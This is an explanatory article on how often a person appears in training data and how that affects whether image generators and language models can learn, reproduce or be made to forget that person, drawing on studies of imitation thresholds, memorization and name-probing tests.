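# How Training Data Frequency Affects Whether a Generative Model Can Forget a Person

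## What it means for a generator to know a person and to forget one

Machine unlearning is the study of how to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. One proposed use is to remove a person from a generative model, which produces text or images. After successful unlearning, an image generator should no longer draw the person's face when prompted with their name, and a language model should no longer state facts about their life.

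A film star and a private person might both ask for a generative model to forget them. The star may appear in tens of thousands of the model's training images and in a great deal of text, while the private person may appear only in a few wedding photographs and on one employer's website. How well forgetting works for each depends largely on training frequency, which is how often a person appears in a model's training data, counted in images for image generators and in text mentions for language models. Developers often keep their training data closed, so researchers use fame as a proxy, measured for example by views of a person's Wikipedia page. Fame tends to rise with training frequency, but the two are not the same. Most direct evidence on how frequency affects forgetting comes from language models, and much of the evidence for image generators is indirect.

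Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, to make companies delete their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it is unsettled how far this right applies to trained models.

### How an image generator turns a name into a face

Many image generators are diffusion models, which are at bottom noise removers. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give a plain account of the training. The developers take an image x, choose a noise level t and blend in random noise ε:

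x′ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The factor aₜ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as t grows, so x′ is mostly noise when t is large. The network receives x′ and predicts ε, and training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the squared error of that prediction. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing some noise at each step.

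The prompt steers this process through a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced and that Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, follows. The denoising runs on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Layers called cross-attention then feed those vectors into the denoising network:

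Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the half-finished image, the keys K and values V come from the text, and d is the length of a query or key vector. Each position in the image gets a score against each token. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the values mixed in those proportions. At every denoising step, the vectors for "Jodie Foster" can therefore shape the region where a face is forming.

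A generator learns to link a name to a face during training, when captions containing the name are repeatedly paired with pictures of that face. Each pair changes the model's weights slightly, so three captioned pictures change them very little.

Two papers have looked more closely at where a model links a name to a person's appearance. *MagicNaming* (2024) found that in SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, a celebrity's identity sits in the text vectors at the positions of the name. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied a later stage of generation in three newer models built from stacked transformer blocks. They ranked the blocks by how strongly the name's tokens influenced the image there. They then gave the top-ranked blocks a prompt with a generic placeholder in place of the name, while the other blocks still received the name.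 In the FLUX model, celebrities faded from the output much faster than animals did, which suggests that a few blocks carry much of what the model uses to draw a famous person. The model's weights were unchanged, so it could still draw the celebrity if those blocks received the name.

Current image generators differ in how they combine text and images. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes one family that processes text and image in shared attention layers and another that generates an image token by token, much as a language model generates text. Much of the research on people uses the older Stable Diffusion models, and its findings may not carry over to either family.

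### How a language model comes to state facts about a person

A language model's knowledge of people is a by-product of predicting the next token of a text. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete a phrase such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They blocked chosen connections inside the network and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

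Recall runs in three steps. Across the early layers, the vector at the last token of the subject's name comes to encode attributes associated with the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's vector pointed to words like "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Next, information about the relation (such as "is owned by") moves to the final position of the phrase. In the upper layers, attention extracts the matching attribute from the subject's vector. Blocking the path from the name to the final position cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Both models are small by today's standards, and the experiment covers only successful recall because the sample contained only facts that the models got right.

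Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) partly explains how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, handles less familiar names. The model declines to answer by default. When a prompt names someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, internal features for "known entities" become active and switch off that default. For an invented name, Michael Batkin, the features stay inactive and the model declines. When the researchers activated them artificially, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention if a name is familiar to the model but nothing else about the person is, which is likely for someone mentioned only a few times in the training data. *Do I Know This Entity?* also found internal signals of whether a model can recall facts about an entity.

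For statistical reasons alone, a language model is prone to errors about people who rarely appear in its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. The paper analyzes arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

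A fluent biography is therefore poor evidence that a model knows a person. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses a stricter test: a model recognizes a person only if it states a specific, correct fact that it could neither guess nor take from the question. Li and Shi tested 36 language models on 4,685 people, tools and other entities. Every model recognized the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. On average, 40% of the models recognized a given working researcher, and only 12% recognized a given gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many accomplished people are nearly unknown to most models even before anyone tries to make the models forget them.

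### Copying, imitating and inventing a face

With image generators, people often run together three behaviours that have different causes and different consequences for forgetting.

Memorization is the near-exact reproduction of a particular training image. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, it produced an almost identical copy of one photograph from its training set. They then generated 500 images for each of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and found near-copies of 94 of those training images under their strict definition. Most of the 94 had at least a hundred duplicates in the data, though the search had targeted duplicated images. Repetition is not strictly necessary for memorization. Google's Imagen, a larger model, reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images in its training data, each of which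 appeared there only once.

Imitation means producing a recognizable likeness of a person in new scenes. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, the same Stable Diffusion model drew an unmistakable Obama that didn't closely match any single training picture. The term comes from *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* by Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024). They estimated how many training images of a person a model needs before it can imitate them, and they call this number the imitation threshold.

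Fabrication occurs when the model has not linked a name to a particular person's appearance. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared images generated from real names with images generated from similar invented names. "Jodie Foster" produced images of the actress, while "Jolie Fuster" produced a realistic woman who does not exist, with features based on the sex and ethnicity the name suggests. (The paper's term for what we call imitation is "identity memorization.") For the least famous tenth of the real people in the dataset, a classifier could hardly distinguish images for the real name from images for the invented one. So if a private person enters their own name and gets a convincing portrait, it most likely shows someone who does not exist.

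What a model must forget depends on how it produces the face. If it has memorized a photograph, which can expose even someone with very few pictures in the data, it must forget that photograph. If it imitates the face, it must forget a likeness learned from hundreds or thousands of pictures. If it fabricates the face, it has no likeness of the person to forget.

### Measuring a likeness

To tell imitation from fabrication, researchers use face similarity. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the similarity of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

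similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose a toy network uses three numbers per face, and a real photograph of a person gives (1, 2, 2). Three generated images give (2, 1, 2), (2, −1, 2) and (2, 1, −2). All four vectors have length 3, so each image's similarity to the photograph is their dot product divided by 9. The similarities are 8/9 ≈ 0.89, 4/9 ≈ 0.44 and 0. Studies usually report the average over several images, here 0.44, which hides the fact that the first image closely resembles the person and the third looks like someone else.

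In Stable Diffusion 1.1, Verma and colleagues found average scores near 0 for people with few training images and about 0.5 for the most-pictured celebrities. A score of 0.5 indicates a strong likeness, because even real photographs of the same person score below 1 against each other. When 15 volunteers rated generated images of 40 celebrities for resemblance, their ratings closely tracked the automatic scores (a rank correlation of 0.85). The choice of network affects the scores, which were distorted with an earlier candidate, FaceNet, because it had trouble telling apart people from certain demographic groups.

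Alper and colleagues found that fame correlates moderately with face similarity, between 0.36 and 0.53 across four image generators. Fame is therefore useful for sorting people into groups, but not for judging how well a model has learned any one of them.

### What would count as forgetting

An unlearning method typically uses a forget set, the data or prompts whose effect it should remove, and a retain set, whose effect it should keep. In image generators, unlearning is usually done through concept erasure, which targets a person, style or object rather than particular training images.

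Such methods can aim at suppression, which stops a model from showing what it has learned, or removal, which takes that information out of its weights. An output filter that blocks pictures of a celebrity is a form of suppression. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks Spiderman must itself have learned what Spiderman looks like. By the same logic, a company that filters out a private person's face has to keep some means of recognizing it.

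Editing a model's weights does not necessarily make it forget a person, because the edit may only redirect the person's name to other output. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes methods that steer generation away from a concept from methods that destroy the model's ability to produce it. The two can look the same under an ordinary prompt, so telling them apart requires recovery attacks, which try to bring the erased concept back. The paper's experiments covered objects and art styles, not people.

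The standard for complete forgetting is the never-trained reference, a model trained in the same way but without any data on the person. Pictures that were never in the training set cannot have influenced the weights, so nobody has to search the weights for traces of them. There is no comparable way to remove a person from a finished model, because their influence is spread over weights that the model also uses for everything else.

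The obstacle to retraining is cost. *Z-Image* (2025), which presents its generator as unusually economical, puts the full training at 314,000 GPU hours, or about $628,000. A provider that retrained for every request would pay that each time, and thousands of people might ask. Batching requests would help, but people would have to wait. The expense of training also kept Verma and colleagues from finding the imitation threshold by direct experiment. They estimated that the experiment would cost $10 million for a single person or style with 100,000 available images.

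Developers therefore use approximations. Some methods organize training so that a deletion requires only partial retraining, but developers cannot apply them to a model already trained in the ordinary way. Others adjust the finished weights and come with a proof that the result resembles a retrained model, but Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all of these were built for classifiers. Most unlearning methods for generative models, including many that edit weights, suppress information rather than remove it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, explains that suppression is more practical because true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which scales badly and may damage its other abilities.

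The never-trained reference has limits. Someone has to decide which data count as the person's, and this is a judgement call for group photographs or captions that misspell the name. Even without the person's data, a language model can produce their phone number, and a model trained on similar people may correctly infer something private about them from details in the prompt. Unlearning should therefore be judged against what the reference model would output, which may include some private information.

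Under this standard, unlearning the star's face means bringing the similarity score down from perhaps 0.5 to near 0, because a generator that never saw the star would invent a face for the name. The private person's score is probably near 0 already, so a method that did nothing would pass the same test, unless someone had first established that the model knew the person.

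## How many training images it takes to reproduce a face

An image generator can draw a recognizable face once its training data includes enough images of that person, a number called the imitation threshold. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) places this threshold between about 280 and 630 images for the four models tested. The paper revises the 2024 study that introduced the concept and replaces all of the earlier thresholds, changing one by almost 30%.

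They hope the number can support privacy and copyright claims and help developers judge whose face a model might reproduce. That depends on what the number measures and how well it applies to any one person.

### The definition and the ideal experiment

Suppose a developer could train the same model many times on data that differ only in how many images show a certain person. Let M(k) be the model whose training data include exactly k images of the person, and let p be a prompt with the person's name. The function R equals 1 if the person is recognizable in the images that the model generates from p, and 0 otherwise. The imitation threshold is the smallest k that works:

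imitation threshold = min { k : R(M(k), p) = 1 }

This definition is causal because it concerns what would happen to one person's likeness if only the number of images changed. The direct way to find the threshold is to train the models and look for the k at which M(k) produces that likeness and M(k − 1) does not.

If extra images never make the likeness worse, a researcher can find the threshold by binary search, halving the range with each model trained, instead of training a model for every possible number of images k. For a person with 100,000 images, that takes about 17 models, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Verma and colleagues cite a cost of about $600,000 for training Stable Diffusion once, so 17 models come to roughly their estimate of $10 million per person.

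### Estimating the threshold from a finished model

Their substitute, MIMETIC², compares many people within one trained model. Stable Diffusion 1.1's training data contains 3 images of the singer Samara Joy, 273 of the actress Jillie Mack, about 10,000 of the novelist Stephen King and about 90,000 of Johnny Depp. If people are otherwise alike, Mack's result shows what the model would do with any celebrity who had 273 images. The team compiled lists of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, each covering a wide range of image counts.

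Searching captions for a person's name is not enough to count their images. The developers of all four models used versions of LAION, a public collection of links to captioned web images. In the team's search of LAION, only about 60% of the images whose captions named a person showed that person. The team therefore checked the images with a face-recognition network, which needed reference photographs of each person. To get these, they took the first hundred results of a Google image search, used software to pick out a group of faces that closely resembled one another, and inspected the choice by hand. The inspection was necessary because, for Miguel Bezos, the software had picked only faces of Jeff Bezos.

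An image counted if a face in it had a similarity above 0.46 to any of the person's reference photographs. This cutoff lies halfway between 0.36, the highest average similarity the team found between two different people, and 0.56, the lowest they found among photographs of the same person. For anyone with more than 100,000 matching captions, they checked a sample of up to 100,000 images and scaled up the result:

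count = captions naming the person × (images showing the person / images checked)

If 150,000 captions named an actor and 60,000 of 100,000 checked images showed the actor's face, the estimated count would be 90,000.

For everyone else, the team counted the matching images directly. About a quarter of the links in LAION no longer worked, and the paper describes no correction for this in the direct counts. If the dead links are spread evenly, a person with a count of 400 had about 540 images when the model was trained.

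The team then generated 1,000 images per person by running each of five prompts, such as "a photorealistic close-up photograph of X", 200 times from different random noise. They worded the prompts differently from the training captions so that the model would be less likely to copy a memorized photograph. The scores were almost the same across the five prompts.

Each person's score is the average face similarity between the generated images and the ten training images that most resemble them. Samuel L. Jackson's case best shows why only ten are used. His training photographs show him at different ages, with and without hair or a beard, but the model generates only a bald, middle-aged Jackson. Comparing the generated images with all the photographs would have lowered his score even though the likeness is good.

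The team chose the face-recognition network InsightFace after testing eight candidates on 60 celebrities from six demographic groups. With InsightFace, the average similarity between different people was 0.03 for white men and 0.08 for Black women. With FaceNet, the averages were 0.14 and 0.36, so an invented face could have counted as a partial likeness of a Black woman.

Finally, the team sorted the people by image count and used PELT, a change-detection algorithm, to find the first place in the list where the average score shifts. Such an algorithm usually divides the list into segments and adds up the squared differences between each score and its segment's average. It accepts a division only if the division lowers the total by more than a fixed penalty.

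If six people have scores of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the squared differences from their mean add up to about 0.148. Splitting the list after the third person and measuring each group from its own mean lowers the total to about 0.013. This reduction of 0.135 is larger than a penalty of 0.1, so the algorithm accepts the split, and the image count at that point becomes the threshold.

The algorithm can also find a threshold when the scores don't jump. If the six scores rise evenly (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5), the total is 0.175 without a division and 0.04 with one in the middle. The reduction is again 0.135, so the algorithm would place the threshold in the same position. Determining whether likeness appears suddenly therefore requires separate evidence.

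### The estimates

The newest thresholds for faces are averages over 1,000 random subsets of the people on each list, whereas the first version of the paper reported the change point for the full list.

| Model | Image–caption pairs in the training data | Celebrities, 2025 | Politicians, 2025 | Celebrities, 2024 | Politicians, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model (LDM) | 400 million | 626 | 449 | – | – |
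| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 364 | 234 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 364 | 234 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 527 | 369 |

The revision changed the face thresholds by 2% to 29%. The thresholds for art styles, which the team studied in the same way, changed more. For classical painters in Stable Diffusion 1.1, the threshold rose from 112 images to 304. These results are safer to read as "a few hundred images" than as exact numbers.

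The paper gives two margins of error for the celebrity threshold in Stable Diffusion 1.1, 399 ± 3 and 399 ± 85. These are consistent if 85 is the standard deviation of the estimates across the 1,000 subsets, because the standard error of their average would then be 85 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 3. The wider margin is more informative because it shows how much the estimate varies with the celebrities sampled.

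Verma and colleagues checked the threshold against human judgement, using the volunteers' ratings that had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the similarity scores. Half of the 40 celebrities in that study had counts below the threshold and half above it. The volunteers rated resemblance from 1 to 5, and the team treated a rating of 3 or more as a successful imitation. The ratings matched the threshold's predictions in 82.5% of cases, compared with about half for guessing.

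That is good evidence that people with many images are recognizable and people with few are not, but it doesn't show that the threshold is 399. Only 26 of the 400 celebrities have between 399 and 600 images, so a threshold of 600 would have changed the prediction for about two of the 40 people in the study.

Likeness also keeps improving above the threshold. In the first version of their paper, Verma and colleagues listed every change point the algorithm found. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a second one at 8,571 images for celebrities and 4,688 for politicians, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had one at 9,650 and 8,666, respectively. A model has probably learned the face of someone with 50,000 images better than that of someone with 500, even though both are above the threshold.

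### Why the thresholds differ

Politicians have a lower threshold than celebrities in all four models. Verma and colleagues suspect that the kind of photograph explains the difference. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians appeared alone in about twice as many pictures as celebrities did. When a picture has only one face, the model can more easily link that face to the name in the caption.

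They attribute the higher thresholds in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to its text encoder, OpenCLIP, since all the version 1 models use CLIP. As evidence, they report that versions 1.1 to 1.5 had nearly identical thresholds for politicians (252 in version 1.2 and 234 in the others). This is weak evidence, because the version 1 models also share their training data, and version 2.1 was trained on a larger collection. Isolating the encoder's effect would require changing the encoder while keeping the data the same.

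Dataset size seems to matter less than one might expect. At the celebrity threshold, a person's pictures make up about one in 640,000 training images for LDM, one in 5.8 million for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and one in 9.5 million for version 2.1. These shares differ by a factor of about 15, while the number of pictures of the person differs by a factor of less than two. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But if the count matters rather than the share, adding billions of other pictures to the dataset doesn't make a few hundred pictures of a person harmless.

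### When the count is misleading

Some people's scores are far from what their counts predict. The actress Thandiwe Newton has 172 images in the data for Stable Diffusion 1.1, well below the threshold, but she scored 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04.

The explanation is that she was credited as Thandie Newton for much of her career, and the team found another 12,177 images under that spelling. That brings her total to 12,349, about 72 times the original count. The text encoder gives the two spellings very similar vectors (a cosine similarity of 0.96), so a prompt with one name can draw on pictures captioned with the other.

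Verma and colleagues found that most celebrities with a low image count and a high score had another name. The evidence for this is stronger for some celebrities than for others. They report 492 images of the musician DJ Kool Herc under that name and 269 under Kool Herc, for a total of 761, well above the threshold of 399. But their chart of celebrities gives him only 140 images, and adding 269 would bring him to 409, just above the threshold.

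Other names on their list probably lead to undercounts too. The basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar appears under his birth name, Lew Alcindor, with 508 images, and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo appears under the misspelling "Christiano Ronaldo", with 980. Anyone who wants to know how well a model has learned a person, or to remove the person's pictures from the training data, has to search for every name and common misspelling.

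The television personality Cacee Cobb is the opposite case, with a low score despite having 706 images, well above the threshold. She is alone in only 6 of them. When a caption names one person but the picture shows four, the pair doesn't indicate which face belongs to the name. Sofia Hellqvist, now a Swedish princess, is alone in 67 of her 1,296 images, and the social media star Charli D'Amelio is alone in 82 of her 472.

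Verma and colleagues attribute only 20% of the cases in which a person has a high count and a low score to group photographs. They found no common cause for the rest.

The count also leaves out pictures whose captions don't name the person. To see how common these are, the team downloaded 100,000 random images and searched them for the faces of ten of the most-pictured celebrities. They found Abraham Lincoln in 52 images, only one of which had his name in the caption. They report the other 51 as a miss rate of 0.051% and conclude that the problem is negligible.

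But 0.051% is a share of all the images in the sample, and the method missed 98% of the pictures of Lincoln. In the first version, Verma and colleagues scaled the misses up to the full dataset and estimated that it held about 1.17 million uncaptioned images of Lincoln, while their method counted 70,722. For Kate Middleton, they estimated 759,000 uncaptioned images and counted 220,536. These figures are rough because they rest on a few dozen faces at most and some of the matches may be wrong.

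Counting only images captioned with a person's name may not affect the imitation threshold much. A picture of Lincoln without his name does little to teach the model what "Abraham Lincoln" looks like, so images that name him may be the right ones to count. The unnamed pictures matter more for forgetting. A reference model trained without Lincoln would have to exclude them too, and a search for his name would miss nearly all of them.

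### Testing the assumptions

The method estimates a causal quantity without running the causal experiment, so it depends on three assumptions: that people on the same list are interchangeable, that nothing else affects both the count and the score, and that every image of a person contributes equally. Verma and colleagues tested all three and concluded that they hold, but the tests are less decisive than that conclusion implies.

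To test interchangeability, they compared the scores of all pairs of people whose counts differed by less than 10. The average difference was 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. However, positive and negative differences cancel out in such an average, so it can be close to zero even if individual pairs differ a lot. About 50 of the celebrities also have fewer than ten images each. They alone form more than a thousand pairs, and nearly all of them should score close to 0 anyway. The test provides little evidence about people with several hundred images, which is where the threshold lies.

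To look for confounders, the team ran an experiment in which they set the number of images themselves. They picked ten people who had become prominent in politics after the training data were collected, among them Javier Milei and Akshata Murty. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 (trained the finished model further) on between 50 and 800 images of each person. Each time, they added random LAION images to bring the total to 10,000 and trained the model on each image once.

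| Images of the person | 50 | 100 | 200 | 250 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

In the original model, politicians above the threshold averaged a score of 0.26. The fine-tuned models reached that score at 250 images, close to the 234 that the first version's method had given for Stable Diffusion 1.4. This is the best evidence that the threshold is about right, because the researchers set the image count themselves, so nothing else about the person could have influenced it.

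Still, fine-tuning differs from the original training. In the experiment, 250 images made up 2.5% of the data, while 234 images are about one ten-millionth of the original dataset. The model could also already draw faces before fine-tuning. The results differ most below the threshold. After fine-tuning on 150 images, the average score was 0.19, whereas the two celebrities with image counts close to Thandiwe Newton's original 172 scored 0.01 and 0.04 in the ordinary model. This comparison involves different people and slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, but the gap is large. The close agreement at about 250 images could be partly luck.

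The fine-tuning results also show no sudden jump. Each doubling from 50 to 800 images added between 0.05 and 0.09 to the average score. The average could rise smoothly even if each of the ten people had a sharp threshold at a different count, but a single threshold for all of them would still be misleading.

To test the third assumption, the team drew 400 images at random from a larger pool of one person's pictures and fine-tuned the model on them. They repeated this 20 times for each of five people. Each person's scores varied little between draws, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or 0.03. One would expect this even if some images were far more useful than others, because large random draws from the same pool contain roughly the same mix of good and bad pictures. A better test would compare 400 solo portraits with 400 group photographs.

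In the same experiment, the same number of images did not reproduce every person equally well. With 400 images each, the five people had average scores ranging from 0.30 for Murty to 0.38 for the Lebanese cleric Hashim Safi al-Din. These differences are modest but too large to come from the random draws.

Cobb's 706 images are strong evidence against the third assumption. In the first version, Verma and colleagues acknowledged that people who appear mostly in close-ups score higher than people who appear mostly in crowds. They also name image resolution, the variety of the pictures and how well the captions match the images as factors that their count does not account for.

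### Frequency and image generation in general

Other researchers have found that frequency matters for much more than faces. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) covers 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, eight of which test text-to-image generation. Its counting method resembles the one for faces. The researchers searched captions and images separately for each concept and kept only the examples where both matched, because captions and images often disagreed.

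"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" reports that models perform better on concepts that are more frequent in the training data, but that steady gains require exponentially more examples. The results from models fine-tuned on images of politicians fit that pattern over their limited range, since each doubling of the images brought a roughly similar gain. On this view, the threshold is the point on a gradual curve where people start to recognize the face.

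Frequency explains only part of how well a model follows a prompt. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) examined prompts that describe a relation, such as a dog chasing a ball. The researchers selected relations whose reverse (a ball chasing a dog) never appeared in the training data, and averaged five ratings of how well each image matched its prompt. The average rating rose by 0.31 for each tenfold increase in a relation's frequency. The correlation between frequency and rating was 0.421, so frequency accounted for about 18% of the variation in ratings.

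The ratings were lower when the object of the relation often appeared as a subject elsewhere in the training data. Learning from other images can therefore interfere with a model's ability to produce the combination in the prompt. Something similar may happen with people who are usually photographed with others, though this study did not include named individuals.

Even well-known people are rare in the training data compared with ordinary words. *Nightshade* (2023), a paper on sabotaging image generators with doctored training images, measured word frequencies in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION with 600 million image–caption pairs. Six out of ten concepts each appeared in at most 0.04% of the captions, or 240,000 captions. The paper treats this as sparse, but a celebrity at the threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1 has 399 images among 2.3 billion, a share more than 2,000 times smaller than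 0.04%.

### Applying the threshold to one person

The definition refers to one person, but the method estimates a single threshold for a whole group. Verma and colleagues state that they can estimate a threshold for art styles, but not for Van Gogh in particular. Likewise, they can estimate one for celebrities or for politicians, but not for a particular member of either group. Their lists of celebrities and politicians did not include ordinary people, whose pictures may differ from those of public figures in ways that shift the threshold.

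The number of images is most informative when it is very low or very high. A private person with three captioned photographs almost certainly has too few for one of these models to have learned their face, while a film star with 50,000 almost certainly has enough. For someone with between about a hundred and a few thousand images, whether a model learns the face depends on how often they appear alone, which other names they use and how clear the pictures are. A famous person can also have few images. The actress Ayo Edebiri, who became widely known after LAION was compiled, has 19 in the dataset.

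A count below the threshold does not guarantee privacy. In the first version, Verma and colleagues concluded that models cannot imitate anyone who appears fewer than 200 times. Their later experiment suggests this was too strong, because fine-tuning on 100 images produced an average score of 0.16, a partial likeness. A model can also memorize one heavily duplicated photograph of a person whose face it cannot otherwise draw. The threshold also covers only the original training, and fine-tuning methods such as DreamBooth are designed to teach a finished model a new face from very few pictures.

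These thresholds should not be applied to newer image generators. The most recent model in the study, Stable Diffusion 2.1, dates from 2022, and the method requires access to the training data, which many developers now keep closed. Verma and colleagues caution that nobody can know in advance the threshold for a larger model or one trained on more data. A more capable model might need fewer pictures to learn a face, which would put some people above the threshold who were below it in 2022.

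## How to test whether a model knows a given person

Before trying to erase a person from an image generator, researchers should check that it can draw that person. Counting the images of that person in the training data would help, but developers of most current models disclose too little for anyone to do this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though many of the indicators and some of the companies were different. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, scored 14.

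Disclosure laws have not solved this problem. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data on an official form, but the form doesn't require them to say who appears in the images, so even a complete summary would not help much. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX generators, filled in the *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for FLUX 3. The company ticked the box for "more than 1 billion images" and attributed its unnamed private datasets to confidential agreements with third parties. AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026), an outside evaluation, gave the summary 76% for transparency overall but 36% for the completeness of its section on private data.

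### Fame and training frequency

A small study in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* compared likeness with actual caption counts rather than with fame. The researchers searched the captions of LAION-Aesthetics for the names of 50,000 people from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They found only about 10,000 of the names, so most of these people had no picture captioned with their name in that dataset.

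The researchers then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate headshots of 360 of the people they had found. Six volunteers compared each headshot with a real photograph and scored it 1 for a match, 0.5 for "somewhat" and 0 for no match. The average score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of captions. The lowest scores may still be too high, because an invented face of the right age and sex could score 0.5.

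Fame is a less precise guide. In NAMESAKES, their dataset of real and invented names, Alper and colleagues measure it by the number of views a person's English Wikipedia page received on a single day, 1 January 2026. That is more than a year after the release of every model they tested. Someone who became famous in the meantime would have many page views but few training images, and someone whose fame had faded could have the reverse. Fame correlates moderately with face similarity, accounting for only about 13% to 28% of its variation, depending on the model.

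### Comparing real names with invented ones

NAMESAKES is designed for testers who have neither the training data nor a photograph of the person. It covers 1,269 public figures, from the singer Shakira, with roughly 100,000 page views in one day, to the businessman Remo Ruffini, with about 10. Alper and colleagues sampled evenly across the logarithm of page views so that obscure people would be well represented.

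Each invented name replaces every part of a real name with the most similarly spelled alternative on Wikipedia that begins with the same letter. Diana Ross became Dyana Rossi, for example, and Katie Holmes became Kathie Holes. None of the invented names matched any of the roughly 190,000 names from which the dataset was drawn.

For each name, the team generated four images with the prompt "a picture of the person X". A face-recognition network turned each face into a vector of length 1. The first measure, dispersion, is the spread of these vectors around their average:

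δ = (1/k) · Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

Here k is the number of images, eᵢ is the vector for image i, and ē is the average of the k vectors. If a model has learned a face, it should draw much the same face each time, so δ should be low.

Suppose a toy network represents each face with two numbers. For a famous name, the four vectors are (1, 0), (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and their average is (0.9, 0). The squared distances from that average are 0.01, 0.01, 0.37 and 0.37, so their mean, δ, is 0.19. For an unfamiliar name, the vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). These faces vary more, so δ is higher, at 0.60.

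Four faces with a similarity of 0 to one another would have a δ of 0.75. For the base version of SDXL, invented names had an average δ of 0.58, so two faces generated for the same name had an average similarity of about 0.23. Even for an invented name, a model generates faces of a type that the name suggests, so the test has to detect more consistency than a stereotype would produce.

The second measure, centroid similarity, compares different names. The team averaged the face vectors for each name, scaled the average back to length 1, and found the other name in the dataset whose average was closest:

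s = max (ê · ê′)

Here ê is the scaled average for the name under test, and ê′ ranges over the averages for the other names. A high value suggests a generic face that the model also produces for other people, while a low value suggests a face that it produces only for this name.

The team used real photographs only afterwards, to check how well the two measures predicted each person's actual likeness. They also trained a simple classifier on these measures to tell real names from invented ones. The table gives its performance as AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random real name above a random invented one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

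| Model | Share of variation in likeness explained | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 58% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 44% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 35% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 33% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

The invented names are often oddly spelled, so the classifier might have been detecting the effect of odd spelling on the images. The results for the least famous tenth of the dataset, where AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, help rule this out. If spelling explained the classifier's success, the classifier should have separated obscure people from their invented counterparts as easily as it separated stars from theirs.

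The result for any one person is less reliable than these averages. With SDXL-Base, the classifier labelled 27% of the real names as invented, and 17% of the names it labelled as real were invented. SDXL cannot draw everyone in the dataset, so for some of the real names labelled as invented, the classifier correctly detected that the model does not know the person. Alper and colleagues advise against treating the result for a single name as conclusive.

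Shared names are another problem. "Michael Jordan" is both a basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher. If a model draws the player every time, dispersion will be low, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model knows their face. People can avoid this mistake by comparing the generated faces with photographs of themselves, using faces generated from a few invented names as a baseline.

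### Why the probe is weaker on some models

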